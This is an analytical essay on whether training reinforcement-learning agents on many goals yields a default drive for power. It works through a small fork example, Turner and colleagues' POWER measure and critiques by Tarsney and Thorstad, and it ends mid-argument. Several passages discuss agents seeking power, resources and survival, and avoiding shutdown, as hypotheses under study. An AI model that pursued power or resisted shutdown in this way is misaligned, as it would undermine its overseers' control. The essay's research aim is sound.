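# Whether training an agent on many goals gives it a default drive for power

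## Agents trained on many goals, and the claim that they come to want power

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in some environment, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Usually the agent has one reward to pursue. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the trainer instead gives the agent a goal as part of its input and changes that goal between attempts, so the same agent has to pursue many goals. The agent therefore has to learn which situations are useful for most goals. For example, a robot that may have to fetch any of a hundred objects benefits from keeping its battery charged, whichever object it has to fetch.

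Two remarks in the literature on AI safety together suggest that an agent trained on many goals might come to want situations that are useful for many goals for their own sake, and keep wanting them whatever goal it is given. In these situations the agent has power, which *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. A default drive is a tendency to seek some kind of state that operates even when the given goal doesn't call for it, and that can work against that goal. Training on many goals might produce a default drive for power, or it might only give the agent a good model of the world.

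### States, rewards and values

A state is a description of the environment at one moment, an action is one of the moves open to the agent there, and a reward is a number that the agent receives for how things went. The policy is the rule by which the agent picks actions. In symbols it is π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. Rewards that come later count for less: the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for every step of delay. The agent's total from time t onwards, its return, is then

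r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 is then worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent does better to get the reward sooner. The discount factor can also be read as a survival rate, with a chance of 1 − γ that everything ends at the next step.

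The value of a state, V(s), is the return that the agent can expect from that state onwards under its policy. A state may pay nothing and still have a high value because of what lies beyond it. One common learning rule shows how that comes about. Each time the agent passes from a state s to a next state s′, it corrects its estimate for s:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Here r is the reward the agent collects at s, and η is a small step size. Each update moves the estimate for s towards r plus the discounted estimate for s′. Over many updates, value spreads backwards from places with reward to those that lead to them.

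Many systems learn a policy and a value function together. The actor network chooses actions. The critic network predicts value, and the training procedure uses its predictions to judge whether the actor's choices turned out better or worse than expected. Because the critic doesn't choose actions, we can't infer what the agent will do from a finding about the critic alone.

### Why one network learns many goals

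When an agent takes a goal g as input, its policy becomes π(a|s,g) and its value function becomes V(s,g), the discounted reward expected from state s when the goal is g. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, defines a goal as a compact code that represents the goal, paired with a function that measures progress towards it. Only the reward function changes between goals, while the environment stays the same. In the usual routine, described in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), each episode begins with a randomly drawn starting state and goal. The goal stays fixed until the episode ends, and the agent receives it with the state at every step.

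*Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the goal guiding the policy and the goal setting the reward could in principle differ. One could ask how much reward an agent pursuing one goal would earn if it were scored on another. Here, V(s,g) covers the ordinary case, in which the two goals are the same.

Early agents trained on many goals stored what they learned about each goal separately. In Kaelbling's 1993 method, the agent kept a table of values for each goal and updated every table after each move, including those for goals it was not pursuing at the time. The tables shared nothing, so the agent learned nothing about a goal that had no table. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, replaced the tables with one network because goals, like states, resemble one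 another. The route to one corner of a room is most of the route to the spot beside it, but a system that learns each goal separately has to learn each route from scratch. They trained such a network on a grid of four rooms, with goals in only three of them, and it could then reach goals in the fourth.

*Many-Goals Reinforcement Learning* (Veeriah, Oh and Singh, 2018) tested the same idea on an agent whose input was raw images. Its world had two rooms, a door worked by switches and a block the agent could push. This made 5,728 possible images, each of which could serve as a goal. A single network that updated its estimates for many goals at once learned to reach all of them after about 3 million steps. When the experimenters withheld some goals from training, the network still reached 60% of them. The same network reached hardly any goals in either experiment when it learned only about the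 goal it was currently pursuing. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) still uses the method, training a goal-conditioned actor with a critic that takes subgoals into account.

A network that reaches goals it never trained on must have carried something over from its training goals, but it is much less clear what form this takes.

### Means that serve almost any end

Philosophers distinguish instrumental value from terminal value. Money has instrumental value to someone who wants it for what it buys, and terminal value to a miser who wants it for its own sake. An instrumental want depends on the end it serves. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has remarked that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", so a machine whose only aim is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay in working order. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) add in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that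 this reason lasts only until the machine has fetched the coffee.

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a few instrumental aims would help with almost any final aim, so a broad range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. The aims Ngo and colleagues list are acquiring tools and resources, gaining influence over other agents, and preserving one's present goals. Turner and colleagues give an example from Atari video games, where keeping its character alive helps an agent that plays to finish the game and also helps one rewarded only for seeing new things. They also cite sceptics, who suspect that people who fear power-seeking machines are attributing human instincts to them.

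Bostrom's thesis is about instrumental value, such as the reason a coffee-fetching machine has to stay switched on so that it can fetch the coffee. The claim about many-goal training is the stronger claim that an agent will still want power when power no longer serves its goals, as a miser wants money he will never spend.

### The fork example

A very small environment is enough to state the claim exactly. From the start state, the agent can move left to A, a dead end, or right to a hub, where it can wait or move to B, C or D. It can never go back. At the start of each episode, the trainer picks A, B, C or D as the goal, with equal probability. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it reaches its goal and no other reward. The discount factor is 0.9.

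As in the work of Schaul and colleagues, the agent earns a reward of 1 when it enters the goal state, and the pursuit ends there. A state's value includes any reward earned by arriving at it, so the value of A for the goal "reach A" is 1. It would be 0 if value included only rewards from the next move onward.

For an agent that always makes the best move, the goal-conditioned value function V(s,g) is this table:

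| State just reached | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C | Goal D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hub | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A is one step from the start, so its value there is 0.9. B is two steps away, so its value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The hub itself never gives any reward. Its value of 0.9 in the columns for B, C and D has spread back from those goals through the learning rule given earlier. In the column for A, the hub's value is 0 because an agent that has turned right can no longer reach A.

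The best policy turns left for A, turns right for the other three goals, and never waits. Waiting at the hub for one step lowers the value of going on to B from 0.9 to 0.81, and waiting a second step lowers it to 0.729. The hub's value in this example is entirely instrumental. An agent that valued the hub terminally would reveal this by doing worse at its goals in order to be there. It would linger at the hub when its goal was B, or turn right when its goal was A and get 0 instead of 0.9.

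### The argument in four premises

The case for a default drive needs all of the following.

1. Training on many goals builds a part of the network that does not depend on the goal.
2. That part tracks power: it is high in states from which the agent could reach many goals and low in states from which it could reach few.
3. That part steers the agent's actions and does not merely predict how things will go.
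4. It keeps steering when the agent receives no goal, or receives a goal that power does not serve.

Premise 1 is about how a network stores information. The table for the fork has 24 entries, and a network could store them as 24 unrelated facts. It could also store a general score for each state, which does not depend on the goal, plus a correction for the current goal. The obvious candidate for a state's general score is the average of its row.

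If the network does keep such a score, Premise 2 requires the score to be higher for the hub than for A, since three of the four goals lie beyond the hub and only one lies at A. The score need not match power exactly for the argument to work, but it must generally favour positions from which the agent can reach many goals over those from which it can reach few, including in more complicated environments than this one.

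Most of the dispute is about premise 3. The general score could work like a road map, which shows that a junction leads to three towns but doesn't push drivers towards it. The agent would then consult the score when its goal made it relevant. The score could instead act as a standing bonus for the hub, which the network adds whenever it weighs its options. Both arrangements can produce the same moves on the training goals.

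They differ under premise 4, in cases outside ordinary use. One such case is an agent given a blank instead of a goal. If it turns right, that is weak evidence for a drive, because an agent that guessed at its goal would also turn right, since three of the four goals are on that side. Goal A is a cleaner test, because the hub is useless for reaching it, so any pull towards the hub works against the goal.

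There are two objections to the conclusion. The first, the knowledge reply, is directed at premise 3. On this view, the network does learn which states are useful for many goals, but this is a fact about the world, like the fact that the hub has three exits, and is no more a desire than any other fact. The field's vocabulary tends to fit this view. For example, Schaul and colleagues describe a value function for a single goal as "a chunk of knowledge about the environment".

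The retargeting reply is an objection to premise 4. An agent is retargetable if changing one input directs its behaviour towards a different outcome. A goal-conditioned agent is retargetable by design, much as a language model takes its task from a prompt. According to this reply, an agent that turns left as soon as its input changes from B to A must keep its goal separate from its knowledge. The goal would then be in the input, and nothing inside the network would draw the agent towards the hub when the input specifies a different goal.

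The replies can fail separately. A score that influences the agent's choice among B, C and D, but has no influence when the goal is A, would refute the knowledge reply but not the retargeting reply.

### Where the idea comes from

One source of this claim is a sentence in Turner and colleagues' survey of earlier work. They note that Schaul and colleagues' network learned regularities across value functions, which they take to suggest that some states are powerful, meaning valuable for many different reward functions. When Schaul and colleagues compressed the values for their four-room grid into three shared factors, the first appeared to separate the inside of the rooms from the corners, and the other two together appeared to encode which room a square was in. A square in the middle of a room is closer to most destinations than a corner is, so the first factor fits Turner and colleagues'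 reading.

Their remark supports only premise 2 and, to some extent, premise 1. They prove their theorems, which use a formal measure of power called POWER, for optimal policies, and leave the extension to policies learned by real systems to future work. In the fork, an optimal policy turns right for three of the four goals and left for the fourth. It tends towards the hub in the sense that the hub is the best choice for most goals, but it has no attachment to the hub.

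The other source, by Ngo and colleagues, starts from reinforcement, the way training strengthens whatever led to reward. Their rule of thumb is that a system is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal goes together with reward. They write that training on a wide range of tasks breaks up many accidental links between goals and reward, but some may survive. For example, many real tasks require an agent to acquire resources, so training could consistently reinforce the goal of acquiring them. They compare this to how humans evolved a desire for social approval, which went together with reproductive success among our ancestors. In endnote 20, they add that acquiring resources is also on the list of convergent instrumental goals, and that this is no coincidence, because whatever contributes to reward on many training tasks will probably be useful after training too, for roughly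 the same reasons.

This bears on premises 3 and 4, because Ngo and colleagues mean a goal that the system plans towards. On a strict reading of their definition, the system has to pursue that goal even where it serves nothing else. In another endnote, they allow the goal to match reward imperfectly, in which case the system might learn the goal with narrow exceptions. In the fork, such an agent would seek the hub except when its goal is A. It would collect full reward on all four training goals, so nobody could use its training record to tell it apart from an agent that simply knows the way.

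Neither source states the full argument. Turner and colleagues do not claim that a learned regularity turns into a motive. Ngo and colleagues say that training could reinforce resource-seeking, but they call their reasoning pre-formal and do not connect this reinforcement with a value function or an average over goals. They consider a large pretrained network refined by human feedback on a wide range of tasks. They expect a similar analysis to hold for systems that learn to produce behaviour for a goal given as input, but they leave those systems outside the paper's scope.

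## Averaging over goals: how close the result is to a measure of power

Premise 2 requires a score that tracks power. The candidate is the goal-averaged value b(s), the mean of V(s,g) over the training goals. We assume for now that a network stores this number for every state.

In the fork, b for each state is the average of that state's row in the value table. The hub's row holds 0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, so b(hub) = 0.675. A's row holds 1 and three zeros, so b(A) = 0.25. The start state has the highest average, 0.8325. States from which the agent can still reach more goals have higher averages.

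### Average optimal value and POWER

Turner and colleagues take their idea of power from what philosophers call the dispositional view, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They express a goal as a reward function R, which assigns a reward R(s) to every state. The optimal value V*(s) is the largest discounted total that any policy could collect from s under that reward function, so it measures how well an agent in s could do at that goal. Averaging it over many reward functions gives the average optimal value:

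average optimal value of s = E[V*(s)]

E stands for the mean over reward functions drawn from some chosen distribution.

For a goal-conditioned agent, each goal determines a reward function, so drawing a random goal means drawing a random reward function. If the agent is also optimal for every goal, V(s,g) is the optimal value for g's reward function, and b(s) is by definition the average optimal value.

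Turner and colleagues see two faults in average optimal value as a measure of power. It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can no longer do anything about. It also tends to grow without limit as the discount factor approaches 1. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10 when γ is 0.9 and to 100 when γ is 0.99. Their measure corrects both:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

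Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns the total into an average per step, so the 10 and the 100 both become 1. Dividing by γ corrects for the fact that the earliest remaining reward arrives one step later and is already discounted by γ.

This formula suits the fork badly because the fork gives its reward only once. Applied directly, the formula gives the hub a POWER of 0.075 and A a POWER of 0, because it subtracts the reward for being at A, which was A's whole score. Turner and colleagues instead give a state's reward at every step the agent spends there. An agent that stays at A with goal A then collects 10. The mean over the four goals is 2.5, and subtracting the mean present reward of 0.25 leaves 2.25. The multiplier is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, so the POWER of A is 0.25. From the hub, the agent collects 9 if its goal is one of the three ahead,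 so the mean over all four goals is 6.75 and the POWER is 0.75.

| State | Goals still attainable | b(s), reward paid once | POWER, reward paid at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 0.8325 | 0.925 |
| Hub | 3 | 0.675 | 0.75 |
| A, B, C or D | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At the hub and the dead ends, POWER equals the share of goals still attainable, whatever the discount factor. At the start, POWER is slightly below 1 because three of the goals are two moves away.

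The two corrections make little difference to premise 2. If every state is equally likely to be the goal, they subtract the same amount from every state and multiply by the same number, so b(s) and POWER rank the states identically when both use the same reward rule. If some states are goals more often than others, the reward the agent collects for already being in a state adds more to b(s) for those states.

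The numbers change with the kind of goal. In Turner and colleagues' standard example, every state has its own random reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay put or settle next door has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. On the same assumption, A in the fork has a POWER of 0.5, and the hub has 0.8 because the agent can settle in any of four places, including the hub.

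An older measure, empowerment, leaves out goals. It measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it observes a fixed number of steps later. In a world without chance, this is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in that time. One step ahead, the hub has four possible next states and scores 2 bits, while A scores 0. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of how far ahead to look, and that it can give two states equal scores even when one offers more control over the path. The more basic difference for many-goal training is that b(s) averages what the agent learns, which is how well it can do at its goals.

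### Agents that fall short of the best policy

Real agents are rarely optimal. When an agent isn't, V(s,g) is the return from what it will actually do, which may be much less than the best possible return. Turner and colleagues raise the same issue about POWER in an appendix. They point out that some policy has you choose the winning lottery ticket, yet it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery.

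In their second example, an agent has an astronomical number of actions. Half of them take it to a left-hand state and half to a right-hand one. From the left-hand state, half the actions lead to one ending and half to another. From the right-hand state, one action leads to one ending, another action leads to a second, and all the rest lead to a third. POWER is higher at the right-hand state for most reward functions, because the agent can reach three endings from there and only two from the left-hand state. But an agent that learns by trial and error would almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so in practice it could reach only one ending from the right-hand state, fewer than from the left.

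To handle such cases, Turner and colleagues define suboptimal POWER. They replace the best possible policy for each reward function with the one the agent would actually use, which they describe informally as the best one it knows about. Suboptimal POWER therefore rises as the agent learns. In the example, suppose the five endings have random rewards between 0 and 1 and the agent cares only about where it ends up. An agent that acts at random can expect 0.5. One that knows every action except the two rare ones can expect 0.75, the best of three draws, and one that knows every action can expect 0.83, the best of five.

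Suboptimal POWER is the version that fits a goal-conditioned agent. Its definition requires a rule that maps each reward function to a policy, and π(a|s,g) is such a rule for the reward functions its goals specify. If the network predicts its own returns accurately, b(s) for a trained agent equals suboptimal POWER, apart from the corrections for present reward and discounting.

The difference can reverse the ranking in the fork. Suppose an agent has learned to go left for A, but leaves the hub by a random exit whatever its goal is. It picks the right exit a third of the time, so the hub is worth 0.3 to it for each of B, C and D. Averaged over all four goals, b(hub) is 0.225, slightly less than the 0.25 at A. The hub scores higher than the dead end only if the agent picks the right exit more than 37% of the time. The learned score could therefore be higher at the dead end early in training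 and higher at the hub later. Premise 2 is more plausible for a skilled agent than for a beginner, but even a skilled agent's score measures what that agent can do with its options, which may be less than the options allow.

### The goals that go into the average

The average also covers only the goals used in training, weighted by how often each is used. If A is the goal 80% of the time and B, C and D share the rest equally, b(A) rises to 0.8 and b(hub) falls to 0.18, so the dead end now scores higher than the hub. Turner and colleagues acknowledge the same dependence in POWER: if the only possible goal is to be in the shutdown state, then shutdown has the most POWER of any state. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes a story he calls implausibly specific, in which agents trained on a broad curriculum come to prioritise staying alive and gaining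 resources because doing so improved their performance on the training tasks. Even in that story, training would teach an agent to value having many options only if its training goals were spread widely enough for keeping options open to improve its performance.

### POWER on larger maps

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, and Simon Suo calculated POWER on maps too large to work out by hand. They gave each cell of a grid a random reward between 0 and 1, computed the optimal policy, and repeated this for many sets of rewards. On a three-by-three grid, the centre had more POWER than the corners. An agent at the centre is at most two steps from any cell, while an agent in a corner is four steps from the opposite corner.

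In a maze, where POWER was highest depended on how far ahead the agent looked. With a low discount factor, POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and it was about the same at every junction. As the discount factor rose from 0.01 to 0.99, POWER became concentrated in a few cells near the middle. Harris compares two junctions with the same number of exits. One is at least ten steps from the far corner of the maze, while the other is within seven steps of every cell. Only a far-sighted agent gains much from being at the second instead of the first. The same pattern appeared on an irregular map of 220 cells.

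These calculations show that the average behaves sensibly beyond toy cases like the fork, and to that extent they support premise 2. But they used optimal agents and evenly spread rewards, which excluded both of the complications above. Also, unlike in the fork, an agent on these maps can walk back from any cell, so every goal stays reachable and cells differ only in how long each goal takes to reach.

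For a far-sighted agent, those differences are small. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. At a discount factor of 0.99, neighbouring cells can differ by no more than 0.01, and cells ten steps apart by no more than 0.1. Harris notes that his claim about concentration concerns relative POWER, and his animation scales its colours to the range of values in each frame, so a small difference can look large. The hub and A differ by 0.5 at any discount factor because the choice between them is final. A learned score, if it steers an agent at all, should therefore do so most strongly at choices the agent can't undo.

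A reader of Harris's post raised two doubts about whether this average measures power. Every decision in a finite life rules something out, so by this measure a baby would have more power than an adult. And a machine built only to make paperclips could be powerful in the ordinary sense even if it were very bad at everything else. Harris accepted the first point. He replied to the second that such a machine would probably gather POWER for a while and then use it up making paperclips, ending with almost none. The fork has only the second phase, in which an agent's POWER falls from 0.925 to 0.75 and then to 0.25 on the way to B. A state with high POWER is a good place to be before the goal is settled, but even then, Turner and colleagues show that the option with more POWER is not always best for a larger number of goals.

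### Ranking options without knowing the goals

So far the average has needed a list of goals. If power could be measured without such a list, premise 2 could be that the learned score tracks that more general quantity. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) examines how far such a measure can go. He describes a position by the set of lotteries the agent could bring about from it, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. His agent maximises expected utility, and its utilities are generated by a random process that favours no outcome over another, rules out no broad range of preferences, and almost never makes the agent indifferent to everything. Power counts as a convergent instrumental goal if such agents tend to choose the more powerful of two positions.

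If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. Tarsney puts survival in this category, because an agent that stays alive can still do nothing and get roughly what it would have got by dying. If the first position extends the other's lotteries in every direction, as having more money or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly choose it.

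Neither comparison applies to the fork, since going to the hub means giving up A. Tarsney therefore allows outcomes to swap labels. If A and B swap labels, what A offers becomes one of the things the hub offers, so the hub counts as more powerful. The result is weaker, because on this comparison alone he can show only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one.

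He then proves that no such ranking can cover every pair of positions. His proof compares two positions, shown here with four outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to a chance of 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. An agent that likes three outcomes equally and hates the fourth can get an outcome it likes with probability 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that wants only one outcome can get it with probability 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Someone who doesn't know which kind of agent is more common can't say which position a random agent would tend to choose.

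b(s) can still rank every state, because it includes the information that Tarsney leaves out. An agent trained to reach named outcomes is hard to please in his sense, and its average would favour the second position. Training an agent to avoid named outcomes would reverse the ranking. Neither score would be a mistake, but in cases like this there is no single fact about power for the learned score to match, so premise 2 has to mean power relative to the training goals.

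Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser would rank any other position above it, whatever its goals. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, but it can still not be worth pursuing if getting it requires large sacrifices or the agent's prospects are good without it. In the fork, the start state comes closest to absolute power, since all four goals are within two moves. Its POWER is 0.925 when the goals are equally likely and 0.98 when A is the goal 80% of the time, higher than that of A or the hub in each case. Premise 2 is therefore most secure for positions that keep nearly everything within reach. Tarsney adds that instrumental convergence may predict little about what future agents do if they live in a world with many rivals, where seeking power is risky and closes off other good options.

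### Counting goals that no trainer would set

Turner and colleagues address the problem of unknown goals by asking what holds for most of them. They take any distribution of reward functions and consider every way of reassigning the rewards among the states. If the futures open from one state include a relabelled copy of those open from another, the first state has more POWER in at least as many of these reassignments as the second does. With the lopsided goals, for example, A has a POWER of 0.8 and the hub has 0.2. If the favoured goal moves from A to B, C or D, the hub has 0.93 and A has 0.07, so the hub has more POWER in three of the four placements.

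Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that a count like this leaves out the people who design the agent. They choose a reward function for a reason, so what holds for most rearrangements of it may be little evidence about the one they chose. He compares this to someone who could help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most rearrangements of the true moral values of these acts would rank another act above helping, but that is no reason to expect a decent person not to help. The same applies to b(s). If a trainer sets A as the goal 80% of the time, the agent's average favours A, and the three placements that the trainer did not use do not affect that average.

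Thorstad also objects to the way these theorems count states. They suggest that agents will tend to avoid being switched off, because being off is a single state that the agent can't leave. He proposes replacing that state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as ones in which the agent counts sheep. The agent can move freely among them but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Defenders of the theorem could answer that a sophisticated agent would see these states as much the same, but then they can no longer count states. Or they could accept the result, but then Dreamland would be an easy way to make such agents harmless.

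The trick also works in the fork, at least for POWER. We can replace A with a hundred linked rooms that the agent can stay in or move between but never leave. If every state has a random reward between 0 and 1, the POWER of being in any of these rooms is 100/101, well above the hub's 0.8. If the trainer only ever uses one of the rooms as a goal, b(s) hardly changes, and no room scores more than the 0.25 that A had. But some trainers draw goals from every state the agent might reach, as Veeriah, Oh and Singh did with their 5,728 images. For an agent trained that way, the hundred rooms would supply nearly all the goals, and the average would heavily favour them. Premise 2 therefore holds in a case like Dreamland only if the trainer chooses goals for some reason other than that the states exist.

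Thorstad also objects that these theorems use simple forms of reinforcement learning to model agents clever enough to overpower humanity. This objection is weaker against a claim about goal-conditioned agents, since their trainers build them with reinforcement learning. But he points out that a system trained this way may develop internal processes far richer than the training problem. Those processes might affect what the system does with a score like b(s), though the definition of b(s) doesn't depend on them.

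Thorstad mainly objects to the step in Bostrom's thesis from what would help an agent to what the agent will pursue. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Premise 2 is only about what would help. A score of 0.675 for the hub means that being there is useful for three goals out of four, but it doesn't determine which way the agent will turn when its goal is A.

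## Whether a network keeps a separate part for what all goals share

So far we have assumed Premise 1, that training on many goals makes a network store each state's average value across those goals. Anyone can calculate this average from a network's outputs, so it matters only if the network itself uses it to produce those outputs.

### Splitting a table of values

A table of values can be written as the sum of four parts:

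V(s,g) = m + b(s) + c(g) + h(s,g)

Here m is the mean of the whole table, b(s) is how far the state's own average lies above or below m, c(g) is the same for the goal, and h(s,g) is whatever is left over. Measured from m, which is 0.418 in the fork, the hub's b(s) is 0.257 instead of 0.675. Four of the 24 entries split like this:

| Entry | m | b(s) | c(g) | h(s,g) | V(s,g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
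| Hub, goal A | 0.418 | 0.257 | −0.101 | −0.574 | 0 |
| Hub, goal B | 0.418 | 0.257 | 0.034 | 0.191 | 0.9 |
| A, goal A | 0.418 | −0.168 | −0.101 | 0.851 | 1 |
| A, goal B | 0.418 | −0.168 | 0.034 | −0.284 | 0 |

Only b(s) and h(s,g) affect what the agent does. The agent compares states while its goal stays fixed, so m and c(g) add the same amount to every option. Without h(s,g), it would behave identically for all four goals. It would turn right and then wait at the hub forever, because the hub has a higher average than any of its exits.

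Any table splits this way, even a table of random numbers. Suppose an agent stores the fork's 24 entries in 24 separate memory cells. The hub still has a b(s) of 0.257, but no cell contains that number, and changing one cell doesn't affect the other 23. Premise 1 requires a component that an experimenter could find, change and remove without disturbing the rest. If one component stored b(hub), raising that number by 0.1 would raise the hub's value by 0.1 for all four goals, including A.

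Engineers sometimes build such components on purpose. The value network in *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026) has an offset that all actions share, plus a correction for each action. When training changes the offset, the values of all actions shift equally, including those of actions the update had no data about. A network with an offset shared across goals would satisfy premise 1 by construction. Common network designs for many goals have no such offset, so a separate component would have to emerge in training.

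### State and goal joined at the input

The simplest design joins the state and the goal into one input for an ordinary neural network. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues note in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) that every goal-representation method they know of combines the two this way.

The first layer of such a network adds a weighted sum of the state inputs to a weighted sum of the goal inputs. If the network stopped there, with one input for each state and each goal, it could represent only m + b(s) + c(g). It needs later layers to produce h(s,g). This design can therefore compute the average easily, and some hidden units might represent it without depending on the goal. But other networks with the same outputs could have no such units.

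Sakib and colleagues tested how much each input matters, using agents that learned to navigate simulated mazes from recorded data. They described each goal by its exact distances from a set of landmarks, then added noise to those distances. In a large maze, the success rate stayed within 7.6 percentage points of the noiseless result in all sixteen noisy settings, even when the noise tended to reverse the order of distant goals. Giving one of the algorithms extra features for the agent's position raised its success rate in the same maze from 32% to 84%.

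Sakib and colleagues drew the noise once and kept it fixed, so each goal still had its own recognisable code. The result is therefore at most weak evidence that the network relies on a general score for each state and largely ignores the goal. A network also needs the agent's position to compute both b(s) and h(s,g), so better position features would help with both.

### State and goal multiplied together

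Schaul and colleagues preferred a design with two streams. One network turns the state into a list of numbers φ(s), and another turns the goal into a list ψ(g). The value is the dot product of the two lists, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. To train the networks, they put known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal, found short lists whose dot products approximately reproduced the table, and trained each network to output its lists. This was about ten times faster than training the whole system at once. On the four-room grid, fairly short lists were enough for the best behaviour, although longer ones continued to improve the value estimates. Goals therefore share a lot of structure, but that structure need not be their average.

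In this design, averaging φ(s)·ψ(g) over all goals gives φ(s)·ψ̄, where ψ̄ is the mean of the goal lists. This is the goal-averaged value, m + b(s). An experimenter could compute it from the state's list by using ψ̄ as fixed weights, or remove it by subtracting ψ̄ from every goal's list. But both are possible with any set of goal lists, so being able to do them isn't evidence that training set aside a part for the average.

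Factorising the fork's table shows the difference. On its strongest factor, the start scores 1.61, the hub 1.49, B, C and D 0.55 each, and A 0.30. These scores resemble averages, but A scores below B even though both average 0.25, because the factor gives more weight to goals that have more in common. The factor's multiplier is also smaller for goal A (0.30) than for the other goals (0.55), so the factor mixes the average with some of the goal-specific remainder. The factor that seemed to separate the inside of the rooms from the corners in Schaul and colleagues' grid could be a similar mixture. A network trained in one go need not find these factors, because rotating all the state and goal lists together leaves every dot product unchanged.

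Other versions have no fixed place for the average. *Bilinear value networks* (2022) makes the goal's side of the product depend on the state as well, so the weights needed to read off the average change from state to state. When Schaul and colleagues trained a network directly from rewards, they used a value that shrinks with the distance between φ(s) and ψ(g). States close to many goals then have a high average, but no entry in φ(s) stores it. An explicit split need not isolate the average either. *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) divides its network into a part that behaves like a distance and a part that allows for asymmetry, and both depend on the goal.

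### Values for every goal at once

A network can also take only the state as input and output a value for every goal. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) call their version LEO. It outputs a grid of values, one for each combination of goal and action, and the agent looks up the row for its current goal. Each experience updates the values for all the goals in a single pass.

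They tested LEO on Craftax, a survival game that generates a new world for each episode, with 512 goals ranging from collecting one piece of wood to standing next to the final boss. Learning about all 512 goals made training only 34% slower than learning about one. The straightforward alternative, relabelling each experience with every goal in turn, was 264 times slower than LEO.

LEO had a higher average success rate on the 512 goals than the networks that took the goal as an input. It made progress on many hard goals but often did worse on easy ones. On a simpler version of the game with 136 goals, it did worse than some standard methods. Matthews and colleagues think the likely cause is late fusion, meaning that the goal enters only at the end. The network has to compute values for all the goals even though the agent needs them for only one, so it spreads its limited capacity over the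 whole set. A network that receives the goal at the start can use all its layers for that goal.

Their solution, Dual LEO, trains a LEO network and an ordinary goal-conditioned network on the same experience. In one variant, the agent acts on a weighted sum of the two networks' values, and a weight of 0.3 on LEO worked best. The LEO network learned a crude way to collect coal early in training. The other network learned a much better method from the resulting successes, although it never learned to collect coal when trained alone. After 50 million steps on the simpler game, only the LEO network could reach the nine goals with the lowest non-zero success rates, while the goal-conditioned network usually did better on goals with high success rates.

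LEO literally satisfies premise 1, because everything before its output layer is independent of the goal. But that part has to hold the information for all 512 goals, including what distinguishes them. If the output layer is a plain weighted sum, the average output across goals is also a weighted sum of the same hidden units. Matthews and colleagues also squeeze the outputs into the range from 0 to 1, so for their network this applies to the values before squeezing. A part that doesn't depend on the goal can therefore store much more than a general score for each state, and premise 2 would then be true of only one of the many things it stores.

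Each of Dual LEO's networks estimates the full value for each goal, so the method does not split value into a general score and a goal-specific correction. The other variant, in which LEO trains an actor and a critic, performed best when it copied LEO's choice of action for the current goal and gave no weight to copying LEO's value estimates.

### Whether the average is learned first

An argument for premise 1 is that a network should learn each state's average first and add corrections for particular goals later. Early in training, its predictions are wrong almost everywhere, and learning the averages removes much of the error at once. Because the averages come first, they would have their own place in the network, with the corrections built around them.

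In a small model of this, a network has one adjustable number for each state, shared by all goals, and another for each pair of state and goal. It predicts a value by adding the two, and all the numbers start at zero. Every training example for the hub corrects the hub's shared number, but it corrects a pair's number only if it involves that pair's goal. With four goals, each round of examples corrects the shared number four times and each pair's number once. The average error over the four goals therefore shrinks about five times as fast as the differences between the goals' errors.

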